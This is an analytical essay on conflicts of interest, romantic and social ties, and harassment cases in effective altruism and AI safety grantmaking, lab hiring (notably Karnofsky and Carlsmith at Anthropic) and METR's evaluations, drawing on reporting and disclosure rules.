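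Julia Wise, for years a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), has described other ways a relationship can hurt the junior partner. A senior partner who tries hard to avoid favouritism may treat the junior one worse than a stranger. The junior partner may decide not to apply for a grant, or may win one and find that colleagues credit the relationship. Wise once advised two people who were considering a relationship, one of whom worked for a main funder in the field where the other hoped to work. Under the funder's policy, the senior person would recuse themselves. Wise also offered to help the junior person look for money elsewhere, in case applying there felt too awkward. Other funding is harder to find in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder.

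### Why workplace rules fall short

Employers usually write their rules on romance for people who work together. NIH, the US medical research agency, has a policy on personal relationships between people in "inherently unequal positions", such as trainees and their supervisors. An employer can give the trainee a new supervisor, and both people can complain to a manager or the personnel department, but a grant applicant has neither at the funder.

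A grantmaker also has power over people who have not applied for anything. The grantmaker may host a party, choose the guests for a retreat or tell a colleague which newcomers seem promising. Wise has written that junior people at such gatherings often feel they are being assessed, and are often right, while others don't realise they are. One reader of that advice, who had just started working full-time on an effective altruist project, found that more than half the guests at some social events had a professional stake in the project.

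Power can also shift after a relationship begins. Wise knew two colleagues who considered a casual relationship, decided against it, and were relieved when a reorganisation later made one of them the other's manager. In a field where people move between research and grantmaking, a former partner can likewise become a funder.

### The TIME investigation

In February 2023 TIME reported allegations by seven women connected to effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. It interviewed more than 30 people in or around the movement and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people they had told soon afterwards. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people and organisations control the most desirable jobs.

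Keerthana Gopalakrishnan told TIME that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous groups, and had shamed or pressured her when she declined. Sonia Joseph was a 22-year-old student starting a career in AI research when she met a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She said he argued over dinner that "pedophilic relationships" between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge. She said she felt he was grooming her. TIME did not name him.

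None of the published accounts describes a grant offered in return for a relationship. They are better evidence that people with influence over careers can be hard to refuse or complain about than that funding decisions were corrupted. A month later, Bloomberg reported another reason people stay silent, in a passage quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023). A woman in the rationalist scene said her peers had dismissed stories of misconduct by male leaders as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She alleged that an AI researcher she dated had committed sexual misconduct against her, and she filed a police report.

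TIME also reported allegations against a man who co-led a San Francisco group house where effective altruists and AI researchers lived. An ex-girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct, and the woman who led the house with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations. The residents discussed the allegations in a shared document, where one of them assumed that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition. The resident concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27% and 96%.

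Those percentages fit a group of about 31 people, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is about 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is about 96%. The arithmetic is sound if the residents are independent and typical, but it was little help because they had a specific accusation against one man, and a figure for the average group of 31 people can't show whether that accusation was true.

They brought in a mediator from their own community. The female co-leader recalled the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome was the destruction of the man's career. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented and that she believed all the women. In another dispute, she advised both sides while dating the accused man, though she said she did not consider that an official mediation. People who handle complaints in a small community can have the same conflicts of interest as its grantmakers.

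Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement itself was to blame, since sexual misconduct happens throughout society and effective altruism has no membership list from which to calculate a rate. The women answered that the problem was particularly acute in effective altruism because members' high-minded goals gave them moral cover. The number of complaints can't settle this disagreement without estimates of the movement's size and the number of unreported incidents.

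### Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation

One woman told TIME about an influential figure who picked out promising students and steered them towards sought-after jobs. He had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview, and she was surprised to learn she would be staying at his home. When she arrived, she said, he told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her.

The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and a board member of Effective Ventures UK (EV UK), the charity that housed CEA. He resigned from the board on 11 February 2023. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation* that the incident was more than five years old and that Wise had received a report of it in 2021. She told the full board only after TIME's article came out.

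Cotton-Barratt published an apology in which he said he had made significant mistakes and gave a somewhat different account of events. He wrote that he had masturbated before the woman arrived so that attraction would play less of a part in the visit, and that telling her about it afterwards was extremely poor judgement. He said he had suggested her as a candidate but did not work for the employer or take part in its decision. He also said he had thought of them as friends experimenting with unusual frankness, including about sex.

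His draft of the apology said that they had talked about feelings of mutual attraction. When he checked the draft with her, he learned that this had not been her experience. He concluded that she had felt pressure to match his mood and had not been in a position to tell him the truth. He had known that formal power, such as deciding on someone's grant, mattered, but had overlooked the influence he had from being older and better connected. His account shows why a senior person's belief that a relationship is welcome is weak evidence that it is. He also described four other occasions when he had expressed attraction to someone and later regretted it.

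Friendship also complicated the response. In a comment under the board's statement, Wise wrote that she had been friends with Cotton-Barratt when the woman came to her. She told the woman about the friendship, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, he apologised to the woman, and the woman thanked Wise for her help. Wise then learned of other questionable incidents, and she apologised for not treating them seriously enough as a pattern and for not getting more help or handing the case to someone else. Another commenter pointed out that Wise had a further conflict of interest because Cotton-Barratt sat on the board of the umbrella charity above her employer.

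EV UK and its American sister organisation commissioned an investigation led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. In January 2024 EV US and EV UK announced their conclusions:

- Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, and several of them were upset by it.
- Some of this happened after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate.
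- In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop.
- He had recused himself in at least one professional matter, but did not consistently acknowledge other potential conflicts.

The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from their activities for two years from his resignation, required him to take training on sexual misconduct, and reserved the right to veto any grant he sought from an Effective Ventures project during that time. He replied that the overall impression was broadly accurate and that his actions had been wrong and harmful, but said the finding about repeated contact confused him.

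The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's handling of the case, but they thought the lack of a procedure for passing it to a colleague had undermined her credibility. They did not discipline her team but told it to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to alert the boards. Wise has said that her team now has more caseworkers, who check each other's handling of important cases.

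Another case at CEA suggests better policies are not enough. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), a former employee wrote that a colleague had circulated a document containing a sexualised description of a rape she had suffered outside work. Several senior leaders received it in late 2024 and, by her account, did nothing to protect her for about nine months. An investigator appointed by CEA's board later found that the document was sexual harassment under UK law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague left, the chief executive apologised, and CEA hired an experienced personnel manager and introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions. The former employee doubted the policy would help, because the colleague had sent the document directly to several of the people who were supposed to receive harassment reports. CEA now runs EA Funds,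 so its staff may also have to handle complaints about grantmakers.

### Wise's advice to grantmakers

In July 2023, five months after the TIME article, Wise drafted *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), a set of advice for organisations that give out money. She warned that "Smart, caring people have messed up here before." She wanted policies to cover part-time and volunteer grantmakers as well as full-time staff, and suggested that they might also cover people who have no formal role but are regularly asked for an opinion on applicants.

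Her strictest recommendation is that grantmakers should not ask out or date anyone they have funded. She allowed an exception once some time has passed and one of the two has changed jobs, so that the funding relationship no longer matters. If a grantmaker has or develops a tie serious enough for recusal, the grantmaker or the programme should tell the grantee that someone else will decide any future applications.

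Recusal relieves the pressure on a grantee only if the grantee hears about it early. A researcher who knows that a partner will have no say over the renewal can end the relationship without fearing that the partner will cut off next year's income. If the grantmaker quietly steps aside only when the application arrives, the researcher may already have stayed in the relationship for months out of fear. Wise also wanted applicants to be able to read the policy so that they could tell when a grantmaker was breaking it.

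She also suggested that a grantmaker could say "I have a conflict here, I don't think I should be involved", and that colleagues should not ask why. Alternatively, a funder could sort conflicts into "moderate" ones, such as housemates, and "high" ones, such as current partners. Anyone unsure whether a relationship is serious enough for recusal should be able to discuss it privately with someone who handles HR.

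Letting grantmakers recuse themselves without explanation protects both their privacy and the applicant's, and probably makes them more willing to step aside. But it solves only the problem of bias, because the colleague who takes over the application can't tell whether the two are happily dating or the applicant has spent weeks turning down the grantmaker's advances. A funder that adopts this rule therefore also needs to give applicants a way to complain, preferably to someone who isn't a friend of the grantmaker.

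The ban on dating grantees also has gaps, since it doesn't cover people the grantmaker has turned down or people who may apply next year. In AI safety, these groups could include most of the people at a social event. Wise's broader list of ties to consider partly fills these gaps. It includes anyone the grantmaker has strong feelings about or would find it awkward to turn down, so it would cover a one-sided attraction. Most policies cover only partners, although Cotton-Barratt's case shows that problems can start long before two people are a couple.

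Wise suggested that grantmakers should disclose ties to friends and housemates but need not step aside because of them. EA Funds' policy is stricter on this point.

### Which organisations have similar rules

EA Funds' default, that managers recuse themselves without stating a reason, already matched part of Wise's advice, but its practice has been more flexible. One fund manager said they would always step aside for romantic partners, very probably for housemates and probably for close friends. The head of EA Funds said that managers who were unsure were often advised to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion without voting.

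Open Philanthropy's 2025 policy summary also counted supervising an investigation of a romantic partner's grant, or initiating the payment, as a conflict. This is a sensible addition, because a manager can influence a decision without writing the recommendation. But neither this summary nor EA Funds' beta policy forbids a grantmaker from asking out someone they have funded. Another grantmaking programme, which Wise quotes without naming, lets people propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves, subject to closer screening. The main exception is romantic partners, whom it won't fund.

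Some AI safety organisations that train or employ researchers have more detailed rules on relationships. At Apart Research, an AI safety research group, managers must disclose a romantic or sexual relationship with anyone in their reporting line within 48 hours of its start. All other employees must disclose relationships that create an actual or perceived conflict of interest. Board members have the same 48 hours to report a relationship with anyone on the staff, including contractors, fellows and regular volunteers, who can depend on the organisation without being its employees. The deadline may be hard to apply, because couples often disagree about when they started dating, but it is much tighter than an annual update.

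AI Safety South Africa asks members to think about power before approaching someone, and tells them not to use its WhatsApp or Slack channels to start a romance. It also tells them to make any approach outside official programming and to accept a refusal. These rules keep flirting out of work channels, but may move it to the dinners and parties where formal rules have least effect. BlueDot Impact's *Policies* forbid "unwelcome sexual or romantic attention" during its AI safety courses. That rule works best when people feel free to say that attention is unwelcome, and a student who hopes for a job or a grant may not feel free to say so.

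Rules for grantmakers usually don't cover donors' private lives. The FTX Future Fund, which paid for AI safety work in 2022, got its money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Witnesses at Sam Bankman-Fried's 2023 fraud trial described a penthouse in the Bahamas that he had shared with senior colleagues, including Caroline Ellison, head of the linked trading firm Alameda Research. Ellison testified that she and Bankman-Fried had dated. The fund checked its grants for conflicts of interest. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund’s regranting program* (2022) describes a program in which 21 part-time grantmakers had budgets that were typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and staff screened their recommendations. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, wrote that a typical grant also needed another staff member's endorsement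 and an independent final sign-off. The fund kept the part-time grantmakers' names private, which protected them from lobbying at social events but prevented outsiders from spotting grants to their partners. The New York Times, quoted in *NY Times on the FTX implosion’s impact on EA*, pointed to professional ties instead. It reported that the largest listed grant, $15 million, went to Longview, whose advisers included the FTX Foundation's chief executive, Nick Beckstead. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the team resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty" as FTX collapsed. None of this evidence links the household to a particular grant.

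### How polyamory widens the set of ties

A polyamorous grantmaker may have to consider several current partners and those partners' other partners (metamours), while a monogamous grantmaker has one current partner to consider. If a grantmaker has three partners who each have two other partners, applications from up to 3 + (3 × 2) = 9 people could raise a conflict. For a committee of five such grantmakers, the total would be up to 45 people, compared with five for a monogamous committee of the same size.

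These counts are upper limits. If two of the three partners are also dating each other, the total falls from nine to seven. A partner who is a nurse with no connection to AI safety adds nobody likely to apply for funding. The count is highest where people date mainly within their own field, which is also where the same few funders support most of their friends.

The disclosure list also changes faster. If relationships last two years on average, a monogamous person starts a new one about every two years, while the nine relationships in the example would produce four or five new ones a year. Six of the nine don't involve the grantmaker. To keep the list current, the grantmaker would have to ask partners about their other relationships, then give the funder the names of people who may never have agreed to be named.

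Funders can treat distant ties more lightly, as Habryka's draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund did by requiring recusal for partners but only disclosure for metamours (a partner's other partners). One EA Forum commenter thought second-degree ties were much less important than direct ones, and that a funder can't reasonably make its staff keep their partners away from everyone the staff evaluate. The commenter seems right about bias in most cases, since someone may barely know a metamour or may dislike them. But some people have told Wise that they would not feel comfortable applying for money to their partner's partner. Such a tie can deter people from applying at all, and recusal helps only if they know about it.

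Nobody has good data on how common polyamory is in effective altruism. A former data scientist in the movement gave TIME an estimate of about 30%. Several of the women TIME interviewed blamed polyamory both for overlapping ties and for the pressure they faced. They said its popularity emboldened men, who often controlled career opportunities, to recruit younger women into uncomfortable relationships. A plausible mechanism is that having a partner no longer stops a senior person from approaching others, and a refusal can be dismissed as jealous or conventional.

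Defenders of polyamory reply that power and secrecy cause the trouble, whatever form a relationship takes. One commenter called Gopalakrishnan's original forum post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and TIME noted that plenty of people, including many women, share partners enthusiastically. The best-known conflict in AI safety funding, over the 2017 grant to OpenAI, involved an engagement and a shared house. In Cotton-Barratt's case, the boards' findings concerned unequal power, unwanted advances and unacknowledged conflicts, and did not mention polyamory. He wrote that his marriage had been monogamous in practice, but he also listed his new openness to polyamory among the causes of his mistakes.

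The reply is persuasive about what makes a relationship harmful. A grantmaker who secretly dates one applicant is a greater danger than one with three partners who all work in other fields. But the reply doesn't answer the concern about numbers, because partners can be open with each other without telling the funder, and nine ties are harder to track than one. Wise's advice deals with both points without singling out polyamory. Its ban on dating grantees applies to everyone, and its list of ties includes any case in which a grantmaker's partner has a conflict with the applicant, which covers a metamour as well as a husband's business partner.

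## Family and friends in hiring at AI labs

People who meet through AI safety funding also hire each other and invest in each other's companies. The clearest example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and donors behind three AI safety funders bought stakes in it. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led a $124 million funding round that year, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main donors, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022, soon after his FTX Future Fund started making grants.

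### Karnofsky's stake in two labs

Holden Karnofsky had a financial interest in two rival labs through his wife, Daniela Amodei, while he still worked at the field's largest funder. She owned equity in Anthropic and in OpenAI, where she had worked. She became Anthropic's president in 2021, the year he left OpenAI's board. He disclosed this financial interest on his blog.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety directly. He planned to start with safety standards, which he expected AI companies to enforce on themselves at first, with governments perhaps enforcing them later. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that companies may write rules that look helpful mainly to avoid stricter ones from governments, and that someone whose family owns part of such a company might support weak rules through self-deception. The commenter also pointed out that Open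 Philanthropy had stopped routinely publishing relationship disclosures under his leadership, and asked how he would handle conflicts of interest from then on.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. He often opened meetings by mentioning the marriage if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He said he might limit himself to advice without formal powers, or decide that the conflict ruled out this work. He also expected much of the advice on standards to come from AI companies' own employees, and didn't think they should be excluded from the discussion even though their conflict was more direct than his.

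That last point is fair, but listeners know that a company's employee has the company's interests in mind. Karnofsky came from a philanthropy that paid for much of the field, and was only on leave from it. A nonprofit researcher who found his proposals too soft on Anthropic might have hesitated to say so to someone who could soon help decide the nonprofit's next grant.

In 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he would have no authority over grants. One of his reasons was that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company.

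The move took Karnofsky out of grantmaking and into public policy, which one commenter found more alarming. The commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as turning equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of her equity, and that the decision was hers. He said the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He added that he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, whether or not she owned shares.

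He accepted that the conflict was significant and permanent, and said people would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his arguments. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect.

Karnofsky was right that selling the shares would not have made him impartial, but it would have reduced the conflict. His claim about their value is harder to assess. A pause would clearly hurt Anthropic's shareholders, but safety standards might not, because a company that already tests its models carefully can meet them more cheaply than a careless rival. Someone could sincerely believe that standards would cost Anthropic money when they would actually help the company. There is no evidence that this happened with Karnofsky's proposals. Outsiders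 can judge his published arguments on their merits, as he asked, but not the advice he gave in private meetings.

### His job at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce it, but he updated his LinkedIn profile. Fortune reported the move the next month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful AI models, and on safety planning for highly advanced AI. He was a "member of technical staff" and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

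Karnofsky reported to Kaplan rather than directly to his wife or brother-in-law, but Kaplan was close to both. He co-founded Anthropic with them and had been friends with Dario Amodei since they were doctoral students, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If Kaplan had to criticise Karnofsky's work or refuse him a raise, he would be doing it to the president's husband. Almost any manager at Anthropic would have had this problem, since the siblings run the company. Anthropic could have asked an outside director to review Karnofsky's pay and performance, and it may have done so without announcing it.

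Mathews and Goldman counted three close family members in influential roles at Anthropic. They did not report that Karnofsky was unqualified or that the company had skipped its usual hiring process. Few applicants could have matched his experience. He had been working on safety standards since 2023, had led the largest funder in the field and had spent four years on a rival lab's board.

Karnofsky's marriage matters more in this job than it would in sales, because people who write policies on catastrophic risk sometimes have to argue for decisions that lose money, such as delaying a profitable model. He might do this more boldly than other employees because he has less reason to fear for his job and can talk to the company's leaders at home. He might also hold back, since his own family would lose money. Colleagues who think he is wrong may find it awkward to tell him. The public evidence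 doesn't show which of these effects is strongest.

### What the stock market listing made public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. They are two of the seven co-founders, who control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can choose a majority of the directors, which limits the founders' power over the board. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

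The filing also shows that Daniela Amodei held about 241.4 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were worth $14.2 billion at $58.90 each, the price investors had paid in the latest private round. Her total included about 264,500 stock options and restricted stock units (promises of future shares) that belonged to her spouse.

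At the same price, Karnofsky's own awards would be worth at most $15.6 million, and less after he paid to exercise the options. The couple's combined holding was about 900 times as large, so taking the job hardly changed his financial interest in Anthropic, nearly all of which came from his marriage. If his wife gives away 80% of her holding, as she pledged, the couple will still have about $2.8 billion. They also have a reason to want a high price for the pledged shares, because the charities they choose would get more.

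The filing is also relevant to Karnofsky's argument that giving up the shares could affect how Anthropic was governed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei votes 4.6 million shares he has already given to donor-advised funds. So by 2026 a founder could give shares away and keep the votes, though that may not have been possible in 2024, when Karnofsky made the argument.

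Anthropic had to publish information like this because US law requires a company to file a registration statement before it offers shares to the public. The detailed requirements are in the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K. A company has to report family relationships among its directors and executive officers, and how much of its stock each of them owns. For many years it has also had to report transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. These can include employment, so a company would normally have to report paying a director's husband a salary above that amount.

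The definition of a related person covers some ties that the tax rules for charities leave out. It includes a director's or executive's immediate family, in-laws, and anyone who shares their household, except tenants and employees.

| Tie to a director or executive | Family under the charity tax rules | Related person under the securities rule |
|---|---|---|
| Husband or wife | Yes | Yes |
| Brother or sister | At public charities, but not private foundations | Yes |
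| Spouse's brother or sister | No | Yes |
| Unmarried partner in the same home | No | Yes |
| Housemate | No | Probably, unless a tenant or employee |
| Partner who lives elsewhere | No | No |
| Close friend who lives elsewhere | No | No |

The tax rules list fewer relatives than the securities rule because they penalise certain payments, while the securities rule mostly just requires disclosure. The disclosure is for investors, who might pay less for shares in a company that gives its executives' relatives generous contracts. If a registration statement leaves out something important, investors can sue the company and its directors.

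A grantmaker has no shareholders to protect through disclosure, so Open Philanthropy was free to remove most of its relationship disclosures in 2017 for privacy. Securities law also allows some secrecy, but Rijo explains that Anthropic could redact parts of its contracts only where the information was both confidential and not material, meaning not important to investors. A funder could voluntarily apply a similar test and publish any tie that would matter to a reasonable donor.

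The securities rule also has large gaps. It covers directors, executives and major shareholders, so a company doesn't have to tell investors when a research manager hires their partner. The rule applied to Anthropic only once the company decided to go public. The filing came 21 months after Karnofsky was hired, and until then the public relied on journalists and on what he chose to disclose.

The listing may also create new funders with the same kinds of ties. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and AsiaOne reports that nonprofits are preparing to grow in the hope of donations. A founder who gives personal money to a friend's research group does not have to disclose the friendship. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. At $58.90 each, they were worth about $50 billion. If 1% of that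 went to AI safety in a year, it would be about $500 million, compared with the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

### Hiring through acquaintances

Most of the ties that lead to jobs are weaker than marriage. In a typical referral, an employee tells a friend or former colleague about an opening and recommends that person to the recruiter, who then looks at the application sooner or more carefully. Many companies encourage referrals, and some pay the employee a bonus when the company hires the person.

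Referrals are especially useful to a fast-growing company. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, puts the company's staff at around 3,000, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, a net gain of more than 20 people a week. The chart shows 64 people with power at the company, including several who used to work at OpenAI. It doesn't show which of them were friends before Anthropic hired them, or whether a friend recommended them.

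Hiring through referrals can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a lab spends 15 staff hours assessing each candidate, and one in five of the people its employees recommend is good enough, compared with one in 20 strangers. Finding a good candidate would take 75 hours on average through referrals and 300 hours among strangers. But if 50 people come with a recommendation and 1,000 don't, the first group has 10 good candidates and the second has 50. A lab with ten jobs to fill could hire only from the first group and never meet the 50 good candidates in the second, some of whom may be better.

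A friend's recommendation also helps labs judge qualities that are hard to test. Fore (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic's leaders were worried about employees putting money before the company's mission, and that its interviewers had begun asking candidates about this. Someone who has spent years around effective altruists probably knows what to expect from these questions, and may have a friend at the company who can vouch for their motives. A stranger who cares just as much about safety has to prove it in the interview without that help. Labs also prefer people their staff already trust because they have secrets to protect.

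A lab that hires a weak candidate because of a friendship usually finds out sooner than a funder that makes the same mistake, because the new hire's colleagues see the work. They are less likely to notice in safety policy, where a bad rule may cause no visible trouble until it is applied to a dangerous model. Labs could keep most of the benefit of referrals by letting employees recommend friends but not interview them or set their salaries. They could also give every candidate the same work test and hide the names from the people who mark it.

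### Carlsmith's move from funder to lab

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic nine months after Karnofsky joined the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019. He eventually led the team that investigated the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. His new job was to help design Claude's character and its "constitution", the written principles for how the model should behave. He showed the post to both organisations before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself.

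Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic was a career move, which does not make him a relative or close friend of the people there. He would have had professional contacts at Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, already worked there. Such contacts can help a candidate in any industry, but they are a much weaker reason to suspect favouritism than a marriage is. Carlsmith's published research on AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers is also an obvious reason to hire him.

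He and Karnofsky both went from Open Philanthropy's circle to Anthropic in the same year, and both took jobs writing rules or principles for its AI. Anthropic evidently values that background, so it might well have hired Karnofsky if he had married someone else. One comparison can't prove this, but it makes the marriage less necessary to explain why Karnofsky got the job. There is still a separate concern that the marriage could influence how he does it.

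A grantmaker who hopes to work at a lab may be reluctant to fund its critics, even without any friends there. US federal officials who are negotiating for a job generally must recuse themselves from matters that affect the prospective employer. Coefficient Giving's list of ties that staff must report includes former employers but not future ones, though its catch-all for other conflicts could cover them. This seems a lesser concern with Carlsmith, because he describes his main work as research. It would be more serious for a grant investigator with a job offer from a lab.

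Carlsmith also described a partial remedy for conflicts like these. His team published long reports so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers could follow its reasoning on AI and either agree or explain where it went wrong. Readers can look for mistakes in published reasoning without knowing who the author's friends are. But a hiring decision usually depends on private interviews and references, which a company can't publish in the same way.

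### Whether effective altruism is too close to the industry

Some critics think these cases add up to a larger problem. In November 2026, the month Anthropic went public, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wanted humanists to take the lead instead.

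A former head of the largest AI safety funder is married to Anthropic's president and works on the company's safety policy. Major donors have invested in Anthropic, and many nonprofits hope for gifts from its founders. Someone who wants to stop the development of advanced AI has good reason to worry that people in this position will settle for milder measures. An organisation that expects a large donation in Anthropic shares would have a smaller future budget if governments imposed a pause.

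It is harder to show that the ties have made the movement too weak to oppose the industry. Effective altruism has no central body that decides what its members should think about AI companies, and some members are among those companies' harshest critics. Karnofsky said he would choose a pause even though his family would lose a fortune. Beliefs can also come before ties. People who think safety work is most useful inside a lab are more likely to take a job there, and then to make friends and receive shares. They would probably have opposed a shutdown even without those ties. A fairer test would compare them with people who held the same views five years ago but never joined a lab or owned its shares, to see whether those who joined became more reluctant to support measures that would cost the labs money.

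## Safety evaluators with friends and partners at the labs

An evaluator who is lenient with a friend's employer may lead the public to believe that a dangerous AI model is safe, while a grantmaker who favours a friend may waste money or take it from a better applicant. The evaluator's favour is hard to spot because no money changes hands. The evaluator only has to accept a doubtful explanation for a bad test result, or move a worrying finding to an appendix.

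Evaluations also lack an approver. At a funder, a colleague reads the grant investigator's case and can ask for more evidence. Officials, customers and journalists read an evaluator's conclusions, but they usually can't see the confidential material behind them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to trust its judgement of evidence they couldn't see. Readers have less reason to trust an evaluator's judgement if the evaluator has close friends at the company.

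### METR's ties to AI companies

METR studies advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started METR, has ties to Coefficient Giving through his marriage and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Neither connection gives him a say in METR's findings.

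METR has disclosed in a report that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. The blogger SE Gyges quotes this disclosure in a critique of METR and praises its candour.

More than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations use Constellation's workspace in Berkeley each week, and hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits each year, according to The Impact Job's *All Employers*. Participants in its programmes have gone on to work at METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and government AI institutes. An evaluator at Constellation could easily have lunch with someone whose work METR will soon assess. Two half-hour lunches a week come to more than four hours a month, which was roughly the threshold for a close friend in Habryka's 2020 draft policy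 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Such ties are normal in this small field. Transformer wrote that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading lab. If so, METR could hardly hire experienced local staff without hiring some who have such ties, but it can still choose who works on which evaluation.

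If 10 of METR's roughly 35 employees had a close friend at Anthropic, a team of three chosen at random would include at least one of those 10 about 65% of the time. METR could avoid this by picking all three from the other 25, if enough of them had the right skills, but it would have to ask its staff about their friendships before assigning the work.

METR promises on its website to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Its conflict policy includes a good test, which the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less.

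This test is close to the definition of a perceived conflict, and it applies to friendships as well as shareholdings. Its weakness is that METR has to imagine how an outsider would react. A real outsider can't judge much from the statement that "some" staff have strong social ties, because it omits how many staff have them, at which companies, whether any of the ties are romantic, and whether those staff worked on the evaluation.

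Dependence on donors is a separate problem, because it can tie an evaluator to a lab even if their staff have never met. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, but it has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic.

### Amodei's proposal and Gyges's objection

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead on its own.

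Embedding evaluators in a company could make an evaluation much better, because an outsider who sees only a finished report can't tell what the company left out. But an evaluator who works beside a lab's staff for a year will probably make friends there, even if they all started as strangers. METR could limit this by moving evaluators between companies, but it would lose some of what they had learned about each one.

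Days after the proposal, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not. The most serious objection concerned personal relationships. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted, as would a firm whose managers had a similar history with the client's managers. Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same standard.

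Gyges also thought METR was too small to monitor a company with thousands of employees, and objected that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss a government supervisor. An evaluator who writes something harsh may lose the access the work requires as well as damage a friendship. Gyges wanted METR to hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would be sensible even if one rejects the rest of the argument, because METR would no longer be judging its own ties.

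Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. Those ties could bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a friendship at a lab, because someone whose friends mostly fear an AI catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of one.

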